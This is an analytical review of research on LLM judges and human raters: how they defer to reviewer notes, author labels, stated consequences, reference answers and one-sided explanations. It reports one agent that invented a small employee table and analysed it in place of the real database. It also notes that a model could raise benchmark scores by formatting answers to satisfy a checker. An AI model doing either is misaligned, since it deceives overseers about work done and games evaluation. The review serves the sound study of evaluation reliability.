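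Opus was the most accurate judge without a note but the least accurate with one. The note always contradicted the judge, so it was right only when the judge had been wrong, which was 24–30% of the time. The experiment therefore measures how readily judges defer to a note that contradicts them. Notes from a real reviewer, who would rarely be wrong that often, would probably reduce accuracy much less.

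Brown and colleagues suggest that judges may hold firm more often when a test can settle the matter, as with software bugs. This fits Sonnet and Qwen, which abandoned 3% and 12% of their correct verdicts on those tasks, but not Opus or GPT-OSS, which abandoned 37% and 36%. Being able to check the facts evidently did not protect these two judges as clear prints had protected the students.

Chance may explain a few of the flips. Brown and colleagues attribute every change to the note because it always opposed the judge's original verdict, but a judge whose verdicts vary between runs could also have produced a different majority in three more runs without a note. This matters most for their weakest note, in which a reviewer admitted to only skimming the run and thought the agent might not have finished. That note overturned 8% of correct verdicts, compared with 26% for the expert's note. Variation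 between runs could account for some of the 8%, but it can hardly account for the difference between the two notes.

### Which notes have the most effect

Brown and colleagues tested what makes a note persuasive by giving Sonnet 4.6 a set of failed runs and a list of seven or nine kinds of error. Sonnet marked each kind as present or absent, first without a note and then with a note that named every kind on the list. The effect is the share of errors first marked absent that Sonnet marked present after seeing the note, so 100% would mean full agreement with the note.

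| Source of the same claim | Effect | Confidence of the same source | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain expert | 80% | "definitely" | 62% |
| Reviewer | 69% | "likely" | 41% |
| No source given | 62% | "appearing to" | 35% |
| Automated checker | 54% | "possibly" | 22% |
| Another LLM judge | 38% | | |

Changing only the source of the claim more than doubled the effect. An expert's claim swayed Sonnet more than another LLM judge's did, which seems sensible. But an unattributed claim swayed it more than one from an automated checker, so much of the effect came from the assertion itself.

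A related comparison helps distinguish deference from positive testing, in which naming an error leads the judge to look for it and find something that fits. When the expert's note stated that the errors were present, the effect was 46–65%, depending on the grammar of the sentence. When the note flagged the same errors but told Sonnet to verify them, the effect was only 22–24%. Positive testing alone should have made both notes about equally effective, so the difference suggests that Sonnet was also deferring to the expert's statement.

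The note's position also mattered. The strongest version had an effect of 77% at the end of the judge's instructions, 66% in a final message from the user, and 43% inside the agent's record. Repeating it 25 times throughout the record did not increase its effect. These experiments used only one judge. They show what influences it but not how often it was wrong, because no automatic check could establish which errors were really present.

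The direction of the false note made a large difference in the main experiment. The figures below are the shares of correct verdicts that each kind of note overturned, with all four judges combined:

| Tasks | Note alleging failure | Note alleging success |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | 61% | 34% |
| Files | 50% | 18% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
| Command line | 28% | 5% |
| Software bugs | 21% | 36% |

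This may be because a run fails if it misses a single requirement. A judge told that a run failed needs only one doubtful detail to agree, and a long run usually contains one. To agree with a claim of success, the judge has to explain away every defect it has found. The software tasks may be different because the agent had often left passing tests of its own. Brown and colleagues suggest that it is harder to persuade a judge to disregard a passing test than to disregard weaker evidence.

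### Checking the facts and then deferring

Brown and colleagues also compared what each judge did with and without the note, and sorted the harmful flips into three types. In over-trust, the judge investigates about as well as before and reaches the same conclusion, but then reverses its verdict. In hallucination, it invents a fact or requirement to justify the reversal. In under-investigation, it searches less well and stops at the first sign that supports the note.

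The judge in the database migration case over-trusted the expert. It confirmed all 200 rows and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but it still failed the run, adding, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

In one case, a judge hallucinated a reason for failure while assessing an agent that had to sort nine files into folders by size. The judge confirmed that all nine were in the right place, but speculated that the official check probably looked in a different folder, so the run would fail. Nothing in the task supported this. The judge seems to have taken the expert's verdict of failure as fact and looked for a way it could be true.

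If a judge checks only whether the evidence is consistent with a claim, we would expect it to stop investigating once the evidence seems to fit, as happened in one case. An agent had to analyse a company database with about 300,000 employees, but it created its own table of 12 invented employees and analysed that instead. When the judge had no note about the work, it counted the rows in the real tables, discovered the substitution and rated the work 25% complete. When it was given a note calling the work complete, it saw the real tables listed but never opened them. It noticed that the agent seemed to have made up its own data, but called this a minor concern and rated the work 95% complete.

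This type was in the minority. Over-trust accounted for 67% of Sonnet's harmful flips and 75% of Opus's, while the two open-weight models' flips were spread more evenly across the three types. A panel of three models sorted the flips. When three people independently labelled 97 of them, the panel agreed with their majority label 74% of the time and reported hallucination far too often. But the people also found over-trust the most common type, at 73%, followed by under-investigation at 18% and hallucination at 9%.

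In most of their harmful flips, the Claude judges gathered the evidence needed to check whether the claim was true and drew the right conclusion from it, but gave a different verdict because of what the expert had supposedly said. So they did not fail by checking only for consistency. Telling such a judge to look for disconfirming evidence would not help much, because it has already found the evidence and stated what it means.

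Some cases of over-trust are closer to a biased reading of the evidence. An agent listed five East Asian instruments in the Metropolitan Museum and called one a huqin, while the museum calls it an erhu. Both with and without the note, the judge found that the erhu belongs to the huqin family. Without the note, it considered the name close enough and passed the answer in two of three runs, but with the note it decided that the name was wrong and failed the answer. The note changed how much a small discrepancy mattered, and the judge could defend either verdict.

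The Claude judges also flipped more often in runs where they took more steps. Brown and colleagues did not control the number of steps, so this does not show that investigating makes a judge more suggestible. Difficult cases probably take more steps and also leave more room for doubt. The open-weight models flipped less often in runs with more steps.

### Labels that judges rarely mention

When a judge writes "I defer to the expert", its mistake is easy to find. Judges are usually less explicit about relying on labels that describe an author without stating a verdict.

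In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models choose the better of two answers to a question or the better of two short stories, using 100 pairs of each. They labelled each text, for example dating one to 1950 and the other to 2025, and then swapped the labels. If the labels had no effect, a model would choose the first text equally often before and after the swap.

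Swapping the dates on the two texts changed GPT-4o's rate of choosing the first one by 30 percentage points for answers and 16 for stories. It changed Claude 3 Haiku's rate for stories by 71 points. Both preferred the text labelled as new, and neither mentioned the date in its reasons. A date might be relevant to a scientific explanation, since knowledge improves, but it has little to do with whether a story is good. Labelling one author educated and the other uneducated changed Qwen3-235B's choices between stories by 74 points. GPT-4o preferred an answer from an expert to one from an unknown source by 18 points, and an answer labelled only as human by 7. Labels for the author's sex changed no judge's choices by more than 6 points.

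The judges' reasons were a poor guide to what had influenced their choices. Qwen3-235B mentioned the authors' ethnicity in 46% of its reasons for choosing between factual answers, but swapping the ethnicity labels hardly affected its choices. It mentioned the dates in 57% of its reasons, and swapping those shifted its choices by 32 points. The output format may partly explain the mismatch, because the judge had to give its choice before a brief reason, so the reason could only justify a choice it had already made.

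*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), an earlier and smaller study, found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash never mentioned the labels. Its date results for GPT-4o are identical to those in the later paper, so the two should not count as independent evidence.

### Telling the judge what its verdict will cause

A prompt can also include the consequences of the verdict. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked three judges whether each of 1,520 fixed responses was safe. To some prompts they added one sentence saying that low scores would lead to the model's retraining or permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users.

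The judges mostly became more lenient. The largest change came from a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which flagged 33.1% of subtly harmful responses as unsafe without the added sentence and 23.3% when it said release was at stake. This is odd, because taking the consequences into account should make a judge stricter before a release to millions of people. The model wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, and a keyword search of 4,560 such passages found no mention of the consequences.

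The evidence for a general effect is weaker than it looks. Gupta and colleagues report that 58 of 72 comparisons showed either more leniency or no change, and consider this very unlikely to be chance. But the comparisons are not independent, because each judge's results without the sentence served as the baseline for all three consequences. If a judge was strict by chance in the baseline, it would seem to become more lenient in all three. The experiment also lacked a version with an irrelevant sentence, so adding any sentence at all may have caused some of the shift.

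Greater leniency was sometimes correct. Qwen2.5-72B flagged 10% of clearly harmless responses without the added sentence and 7.3% with it. But it also flagged fewer openly harmful responses, 92% instead of 96%, when the sentence mentioned shutdown or release.

### How current judges respond

Most of the models in the label and consequence experiments are old by late 2026. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased*, ran the tests from *Justice or Prejudice?* in October 2026 on two older judges and five recent ones: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. Each judge chose the better of two answers. It also received every original prompt twice, so that Lukassen and colleagues could subtract the verdicts that change by chance. The table gives the remaining changes per 100 verdicts:

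| Change to the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five recent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority allegedly prefers the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1 to 6 |
| The worse answer carries a leading model's name | 10 | 6 | 1 to 6 |
| The worse answer has an invented citation | 13 | 12 | 9 to 32 |
| The better answer has an invented citation | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 |
| The two answers swap places | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 |
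| One answer has an emotional tone | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 |
| An irrelevant note describes one assistant | 4 | 4 | −1 to 2 |

Recent AI judges largely ignore popularity, famous names and the order of the answers. When one prompt included the claim that 90% of people preferred the worse answer, Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the better one and wrote that popularity is not a measure of accuracy.

The five recent judges deferred less to authority than GPT-3.5 Turbo did. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose an answer more often when it had a citation, whereas all five recent judges chose it less often. Some of the citations deserved suspicion, such as a Nelson Mandela quotation about a bird leaving its nest, which was used to support an answer about the life of birds. Distrusting such an answer may be sound judgement, but it often led the judges to reject the better of the two answers. An emotional tone hurt the better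 answer's chances even more, though the rewriting may also have made that answer less clear.

These results do not show that recent judges would resist a note like Brown and colleagues'. A claim about popular taste is weaker evidence than a finding by an expert who has supposedly reviewed the case. The prompt also told the judges to be objective and not to favour certain names.

A model's resistance also does not always carry over to other versions of it. Lukassen and colleagues tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text. A claimed majority changed 6 in 100 of Qwen3.8-27B's verdicts beyond chance, compared with 26 and 27 in 100 for two decision models built on it. Either the retraining or the lack of a written explanation could be responsible, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

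### Is it a mistake to listen to an expert?

A judge that ignored an expert would also be mistaken. Suppose a judge is right 85% of the time and an independent reviewer 90%. In 1,000 cases, they will disagree about 220 times. The judge will be right in 85 of those cases (a tenth of the 850 it gets right) and the reviewer in 135 (nine-tenths of the 150 the judge gets wrong). Without other information about a case, the judge should side with the reviewer, who is right in 61% of their disagreements.

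Brown and colleagues did not tell their judges that the expert was fictitious, and they put the note in the judges' instructions, which usually come from whoever runs the system. All four judges gave up wrong verdicts more readily than correct ones, so they were not following the note blindly. One would expect this pattern if they deferred more often when they were unsure.

With a good reviewer, this much deference would make the judge more accurate. In the baseline runs for the safeguard tests, Sonnet 4.6 had a harmful flip rate of 18% and a helpful flip rate of 30%, slightly different from its rates in the main experiment. Across the 220 disagreements, these rates would turn about 15 of the judge's 85 correct verdicts wrong and correct about 41 of its 135 wrong ones, raising its accuracy from 85% to 87.5%. If the reviewer were right less than 77% of the time, the same flip rates would lower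 the judge's accuracy. With a reviewer who was right half the time, it would fall to about 80%.

The 85% is only an average, though, and a judge with tools often knows much more about a particular case. In the migration case, the judge without the note was 99% confident of success, or odds of 99 to 1. A contrary opinion from an expert who is right nine times in ten should reduce the odds to 11 to 1, which is still a 92% chance. With the note, the judge failed the run with 70% confidence, leaving a 30% chance of success. That change would be justified only if the expert were right more than 99.5% of the time. A model's stated confidence is only a rough guide to the real probability, but the judge clearly gave too much weight to an expert whose reliability it couldn't assess.

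When a note alleged that an answer had failed, judges sometimes treated it as they sensibly would a surprising opinion from an expert, by looking for what the expert might have seen. In one case, an agent had claimed that a film was on a director's published list of favourites, but the web page with the list was blocked. The judge assumed that the claim was true when it had no note. When given a note alleging failure, it found an archived copy of the page, saw that the film was not on the list and correctly failed the answer.

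Only about a third of the helpful flips came from better investigation of this kind. In another 38%, the judge reinterpreted evidence it already had, and in 29% it just adopted the note's correct verdict. If a third of the 41 corrections in the example came from new evidence, they would number about 14, slightly fewer than the 15 correct verdicts lost. Most of the benefit from a good reviewer would therefore come from the judge repeating the reviewer's opinion or reinterpreting evidence to fit it, and the developer already had that opinion.

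Forensic scientists have had a similar argument. According to *Science, evidence, law, and justice*, some people defend giving examiners background information because they think it makes their decisions more accurate. Thompson, in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, tested this with a statistical model based on a large study of fingerprint examiners' accuracy. In the model, an examiner declares a match when two prints are similar enough, and background information can lower the degree of similarity required. Thompson found that lowering that requirement can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person.

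A court may count the same evidence twice. A jury that hears about a confession and a fingerprint match will treat them as separate evidence, even if the examiner declared the match partly because of the confession. Developers can make the same mistake when an LLM judge has seen a reviewer's verdict. Suppose that a run is equally likely to succeed or fail, and that the reviewer and the judge both mark it as failed. If they reached their verdicts independently, with the accuracies given above, the probability that the run really failed is (0.90 × 0.85) ÷ (0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15), or 98%. If the judge copied the reviewer, it is 90%. A developer who wants a second opinion should therefore record the judge's verdict before showing it the reviewer's.

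## Reference answers, where consistency is what the judge was asked to check

A judge is supposed to defer to a reference answer, whereas deferring to an expert's note may mean skipping a check it should have made. Whoever wrote the reference should already have established the truth, so the judge only has to check that the answer under review agrees with the reference. Relying on its own opinion about the question could introduce errors.

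*Judging Against the Reference* describes the usual prompt for this work, which comes from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions. The judge marks each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted, using rules for what counts as agreement with the reference. If the reference answer is a citation count of "120k", "124k" passes and "113k" fails. The human annotators in *Judging the Judges* had to fail "December" when the reference was "December 20", but they could mark an answer "maybe correct" if they lacked the knowledge to decide.

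### What a reference adds

Developers supply references because judges are poor at marking questions they can't answer. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) compared LLM judges' verdicts on mathematics, reasoning and finance questions with those of human analysts. When GPT-4o judged questions it had itself answered wrongly, its agreement with the analysts was only 0.21, where 1 would be perfect. Giving it its own answer as a reference raised this to 0.24, while a human-written reference raised it to 0.67. On questions it had answered correctly, the human reference raised agreement much less, from 0.46 to 0.59. However, part of the agreement comes from the analysts having worked from the same human-written solutions.

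The reference answer given to a judge may be wrong. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 references that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench, a popular benchmark, and found 15 of them incorrect or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 when it was 3. A judge that followed this reference would have marked every correct area wrong.

### Replacing the reference with a false one

*Judging Against the Reference* tested whether judges follow the reference when they have reason to think it false. It took up to 1,000 questions from each of four collections and replaced each reference with a wrong answer. GPT-4o then wrote one sentence-length answer to fit the original reference and another to fit the replacement. For the question of what Iceland is made up of, this gives four pairings:

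| Reference | Answer under review | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Volcanoes | Volcanoes | Correct |
| Volcanoes | Glaciers | Incorrect |
| Glaciers | Volcanoes | Incorrect |
| Glaciers | Glaciers | Correct |

The right verdict depends only on whether the reference and the answer match. Thirteen judges graded all four pairings of reference and answer, and the paper measured how much each judge's accuracy dropped when the references were swapped. In the harsher version, the replacement reference was a random answer of the same type from another question. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 96.0% to 36.2%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

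An accuracy of 49.8% looks like guessing, but the separate pairings show that it wasn't. These are the shares of right verdicts on science questions when the reference was false:

| Judge | Passed a false answer that matched | Failed a true answer that did not match |
|---|---|---|
| *Follows only the reference* | *100%* | *100%* |
| *Follows only its own knowledge* | *0%* | *0%* |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 91.8% |
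| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.3% | 42.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 47.1% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, with thinking | 92.7% | 24.0% |

GPT-4o failed most true answers that didn't match the reference and most false answers that did, as if an answer had to be true and also match. Qwen3-4B passed most answers of both kinds, as if either were enough. The paper attributes the errors to judges relying too much on prior knowledge. That explanation is only partly right for GPT-4o, which seldom passed a true answer that didn't match the reference.

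These results show that judges don't always check only for consistency. The prompt asked only for a consistency check, yet GPT-4o rejected 86% of the answers that agreed with a false reference. A tendency to say yes can't explain these rejections either.

But they don't show that the judges tested anything. A judge that compares an answer with its memory instead of the reference is still checking for consistency. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, suggest that a judge's belief can act as an internal reference even when nobody supplies one. Their judge wrongly flagged 20% of correct answers when it saw the answers alone, and 54% when it also saw the questions. Seeing the question may have led the judge to expect a particular answer and flag anything else, although the two prompts also differed in wording.

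*Judging Against the Reference* tested the influence of belief more directly by taking questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the original reference and making the judge's answer the new reference. The accuracy gap almost disappeared on questions from NQ-Open, a general-knowledge collection. The paper concludes that judges can compare an answer with a reference but struggle when the reference contradicts their beliefs.

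This explanation doesn't fully fit the result, because on these questions the original reference contradicted the judge. If any contradiction disrupted grading, the judges should have done worse with the original references than with the new ones, but they did about equally well with both. Perhaps the judges had little confidence in their own answers. The gap was also small for facts that change quickly, about which a model has less reason to be confident. In some cases the judge's answer barely conflicted with the original reference. For example, GPT-4o's word for the separation of church and state was "secularism", and the original reference was "separationism".

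### Would a sensible marker follow an absurd reference?

Random swaps can produce very strange references, such as one that named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. A teacher who found this in an answer key would suspect a mix-up and might well refuse to follow it. On this reading, GPT-4o interpreted its instructions correctly but reasonably treated the strange references as a sign of an error in the task.

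In a milder version of the test, GPT-5 wrote a false but believable replacement for each reference, and the paper kept only those that all 13 judges considered wrong. On science questions, GPT-4o's gap shrank from 48.7 points with random references to 22.0 with plausible ones, and Llama 3.3's from 59.8 to 13.2. On PopQA, which consists mostly of "who" questions, ten of the 13 judges lost less than two points. The absurdity of the random references therefore seems to explain a good deal of the effect. It would also explain why judges had more trouble when the false reference was a famous person than when it was an obscure one. A judge can tell that Dwayne Johnson did not play the Elephant Man, whereas a name it has never come across might be right.

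GPT-4o still marked about 40% of matching answers wrong when the false reference was plausible, so absurdity is not the only reason for its failures. In another test, the prompt warned GPT-4o that the reference might differ from its own knowledge and told it to use only the reference. If GPT-4o had only suspected a mix-up, it should then have complied, but the gap fell only from 48.7 to 34.1 points for random swaps and from 22.0 to 20.2 for plausible ones.

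Asking GPT-4o to reason before grading widened the random-swap gap to 66.2 points. In the Mowgli case, the judge wrote that the reference was wrong, that the answer repeated it and that the right answer was Shere Khan. It then marked the answer incorrect despite the match.

Larger models were not reliably better at following references. Qwen 2.5 32B lost more points than the 7B version on science questions with random swaps. But GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four collections, and most of the other judges are old by late 2026. The experiment therefore shows that a judge can override a reference, but it is weak evidence that current judges often do.

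A judge has less reason to ignore an ordinary reference answer. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports one error in a manual check of 30 verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge had ignored the reference and accepted an answer to another reasonable reading of an ambiguous question.

Overriding the reference can also produce the right verdict. *Locomo-Plus* (2026) describes a question about a conversation for which the reference answer gave an inconsistent day of the week. Two human judges marked the answer wrong. The LLM judge checked the conversation, found that the event was on Saturday, as the answer said, and passed the answer, noting the flaw in the reference. In this one case, the model checked whether the answer was true, while the people apparently checked only whether it agreed with the reference.

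### True answers that the reference leaves out

A judge that faithfully follows a true reference answer can still fail true answers, because the reference may omit other correct answers. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, found 26 answers that a dataset's reference-based labels marked incorrect but the paper's own annotators judged correct. LLM judges that saw only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.291 to 0.339 out of 1, while judges that saw retrieved facts gave them 0.645 to 0.780.

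The dataset's labels had already rejected all 26 answers, so they show how badly judges treat such answers but not how common such answers are. To estimate that, Feng, Zhang and Chen drew 998 new answers and had two people look up the facts for 400 of them without seeing the references. The researchers estimated that about 30% of the answers the dataset marked incorrect were correct, and that about 4% of those it marked correct were wrong. One rejected answer correctly gave Columbus as the largest city in Ohio, but the references still listed Cleveland.

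A match with a reference is therefore much stronger evidence than a mismatch. On the new answers, the judge that gave a correct-or-incorrect verdict averaged 0.802 on correct answers and 0.027 on incorrect ones. If we treat these scores as pass rates, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.802 ÷ 0.027, or about 30, and a fail has one of 0.198 ÷ 0.973, or about 0.2. Starting from 50%, a pass raises the probability that the answer is correct to 97%, and a fail lowers it to 17%. The reverse was true of the lenient judges of student feedback, whose passes were very weak evidence.

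Feng, Zhang and Chen built a grader, FactForm, around this difference. It accepts an answer that matches the reference, unless the answer also contains a serious error. Otherwise, it consults a short note that another model call compiles from Wikipedia. That call is given only the question, so the answer being graded can't bias the search towards evidence that fits it. FactForm's average shortfall on correct answers was 0.082, compared with 0.161 to 0.198 for the three judges that used only references.

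The facts did not improve grading in every respect. FactForm gave incorrect answers an average score of 0.073, compared with 0.027 from the simple judge. For example, it accepted "9" as the Beaufort number for a gale because its note loosely described gales as covering forces 8 and 9, while the reference correctly gave 8. The simple judge was also more accurate on answers that the dataset had marked correct. FactForm cost about four times as much per answer, and its advantage in average error disappeared when GPT-6.1 Terra was the judge and only answers that all the graders had scored were compared.

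A judge may also follow an incomplete reference even when it has been given the missing information. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked judges to catch answers that cited an internet standard after a newer one had replaced it. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards and, in some runs, a line from a record of replacements. For 24 of the outdated standards, the experimenters had deleted the replacement from the record, so this line wrongly listed the old standard as in force.

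Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of the 24 errors from the texts alone but only one when it was also given the record. GPT-5.5 dropped from 23 to nine, Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to nine, and Gemma 4 26B from 13 to none. The judges also caught fewer errors when the line said only that no replacement was recorded, even though that statement was true. Warning the judges that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for all except Gemma, but it also led to more false alarms. When Shah and colleagues let judges report a conflict between the record and the evidence, Gemini reported one in 14 of the 24 cases, so it had probably detected many of the errors it let through.

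These judges accepted a faulty record, while GPT-4o rejected false references. Shah and colleagues can't explain why their judges did this. One possible reason is that a judge is more confident in a fact it learned in training, such as who Mowgli's enemy is, than in an inference from two abstracts.

### One good answer among many

References cause a different problem when a task has many acceptable answers. Kumar and colleagues had a judge look for errors in summaries of news articles. It wrongly flagged 31% of correct sentences when given only the article, 70% when also given a good human-written summary as a reference, and 85% when given only the reference. A faithful summary may include details that the reference leaves out, and the judge seems to have treated these as errors even when it could have found them in the article.

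This is some of the better evidence for the suspicion, because the judge had what it needed to check the truth but behaved more like one that could only compare summaries. Kumar and colleagues suggest that comparing two short texts is easier than searching an article, but they did not test this. The result also comes from one judge and one collection of summaries.

The reference answer helped the judge on questions with a single right answer. The average of the judge's true-positive and true-negative rates was 0.919 with the reference alone, 0.852 with the source material and 0.645 with neither. Part of that advantage is to be expected, since a correct answer repeats the reference.

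### When the grade becomes a reward

Developers also use references to train models on mathematics problems. The grader is often a program that checks only whether the model's final answer is consistent with the reference. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 answers that one such program had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. An answer counted as correct only if two language models agreed that it was, and a manual check of 200 such answers found one mistake. Most of the wrongly rejected answers differed from the reference in wording, format or notation, for example by writing a range as an inequality instead of an interval.

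These rejections can stop a model from learning. In the training method that Xu and colleagues used, the model attempts each problem eight times, and the method rewards each attempt by how far its mark exceeds the average of the eight. If the program rejects the only correct attempt, all eight get zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Early in training, the program found no correct attempt for 50% of problems, compared with 35% when language models did the marking. Adding a small language model to recheck the program's rejections raised pass rates on mathematics benchmarks by up to 10%.

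Such programs can also accept wrong answers. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) reports that one accepted whole-number answers that were off by one whenever the number was 10,000 or more, because it allowed an error proportional to the size of the number. These programs also produce benchmark scores, so a model that had only learned to write its answers in a form the program recognises could score higher without getting any better at mathematics.

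## Hearing only the case for a claim, and hearing both sides

A reference answer gives a judge a conclusion without reasons, but AI models usually explain their answers. A judge or rater who reads the explanation therefore gets the evidence from the same source as the claim. Whoever wrote the explanation usually chose evidence that fits the claim, so a consistency check will almost always pass.

Evidence that would support a claim if picked at random can provide no support when someone picks it to defend the claim. Suppose a database migration leaves 20 log lines that bear on whether it worked. Each line independently has a 90% chance of looking favourable if the migration succeeded and a 50% chance if it failed. If a judge picks three lines at random and all three look favourable, the likelihood ratio is 0.9³ ÷ 0.5³, or 5.8, which raises the probability of success from 50% to 85%. But an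 agent defending its work can read all 20 lines and quote three favourable ones. It could do this after practically every success and after 99.98% of failures, so the three lines it quotes have a likelihood ratio of about 1, and the probability should stay at about 50%.

Suppose an opponent searches the same 20 lines for three unfavourable ones. The opponent would find them after 32% of successes and 99.98% of failures. The probability of success falls to 24% if the opponent finds them, and success is almost certain if not. A second advocate helps because one side will sometimes be unable to make its case. This depends on the opponent searching properly and on neither side being able to invent log lines.

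### Explanations and the errors people miss

An early experiment with ChatGPT showed how much a one-sided explanation can mislead people. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 crowdworkers judge 20 claims each, half of them false, from a set of 200. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles, trying to fool readers. Sixteen crowdworkers saw only the claims. Four other groups of 16 also saw ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation, its arguments for both sides, ten Wikipedia passages, or the passages together with the one-sided explanation. ChatGPT had read the same passages, and its verdict was right for 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people were right:

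| What people saw | Claims ChatGPT got right | Claims ChatGPT got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, the one-sided explanation raised accuracy from 59% to 74%, about as much as the passages did, and people took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had seen no evidence. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others. Many said that the explanation looked convincing, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic. Lack of knowledge was less of a problem for people who also had the passages, but they still did worse on these claims than people who had only the passages. The groups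 were small, so this difference could be due to chance.

Arguments for both sides raised accuracy from 35% to 56% on the claims ChatGPT got wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on the claims it got right. Both changes were statistically significant. Readers most often said they chose whichever side seemed stronger, and ChatGPT could argue well for a falsehood. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in career wins. He ranks fifth, but ChatGPT's supporting argument simply asserted that he ranks third. In other cases, ChatGPT argued so badly that both sides reached the same conclusion, which readers then adopted. The two-sided arguments did not significantly outperform the Wikipedia passages, which gave readers evidence to check.

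Whether two sides are better than one depends on how often the model is wrong. If w is the share of claims it gets wrong, the two-sided arguments give higher accuracy when:

0.73(1 − w) + 0.56w > 0.87(1 − w) + 0.35w

This simplifies to w > 0.40. ChatGPT was wrong on only 22% of the claims, so the one-sided explanation gave better accuracy overall. At that error rate, a developer might still prefer the two-sided arguments if agreeing with ChatGPT when it is wrong is more than about 2.4 times as bad as rejecting its answer when it is right.

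The experiment can't separate the effect of an explanation from that of the verdict it contains, because people who saw no explanation didn't see ChatGPT's verdict either. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the two by giving 308 people an AI's answers to factual questions, with or without explanations and with or without links to sources. Even without an explanation, people agreed with wrong answers 78% of the time, and adding one raised this to 83%. Explanations raised agreement with correct answers from 67% to 78%. Agreement was higher for wrong answers because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

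Links to sources prevented errors better than explanations did. They reduced agreement with wrong answers that had no explanation from 78% to 68%, even though people clicked on a link in only about a quarter of the tasks that had them. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. One explanation contained the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. When Si and colleagues' participants correctly rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason was also that it contradicted itself. These people were checking whether the explanation was internally consistent, which can expose a false explanation but would miss one that is coherent.

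### Exam answers that people could not check

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, took problems from the advanced entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology so that most participants would be unable to solve them and would have to rely on the explanation. Each of 125 high school graduates judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

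There were five groups of 25. One saw only R1's answer. Another also saw its reasoning trace, the text that the model writes before answering, and another saw a summary of the trace. The remaining two groups saw an argument written afterwards, either only for the answer or both for and against it. The paper's main measure is false trust:

false trust = wrong answers judged correct ÷ all answers judged correct

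Precision is the share of answers judged correct that really were correct, so it should equal 100% minus false trust. The paper's figures differ by up to one percentage point, perhaps because they come from slightly different sets of responses. Recall is another name for the true-positive rate.

| What people saw | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
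| Answer only | 53.8% | 53.3% | 60.9% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 60.4% | 57.9% | 76.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of trace | 56.2% | 55.4% | 64.6% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 58.3% | 56.2% | 75.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 60.4% | 59.1% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues draw a sharper contrast than their figures support when they conclude that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that the other explanations just made people more willing to accept answers. People were as accurate with reasoning traces as with two-sided arguments. Those who saw a trace accepted many more correct answers than those who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. Summaries also led people to accept slightly more correct answers and slightly fewer wrong ones. Of the four kinds of explanation, only the one-sided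 argument increased acceptance of wrong answers.

Most of these differences are also within sampling error. Each group made about 200 judgements. For two groups with an accuracy of about 60%, the margin of error on the difference is:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200) = 0.096, or about 10 percentage points

The experiment was too small to show whether hearing both sides helps. The largest difference in accuracy between groups is 6.6 points. The largest difference in the share of wrong answers accepted is 11 points, but each group made only about 100 of these judgements, so the margin of error is about 14 points. The best-supported effect is that people accepted more correct answers when they saw a trace or a one-sided argument for the answer. Recall, the share of correct answers accepted, rose from about 61% to 75% or 76%. This is the only difference that exceeds its margin, which is about 13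 points. Even this rise is uncertain, because each person made several judgements and there are many pairs of groups to compare.

If we take the averages at face value, the two-sided arguments would again lead to more accurate judgments than the one-sided argument only when the model is wrong more than about 40% of the time. They did better here because half the answers were wrong.

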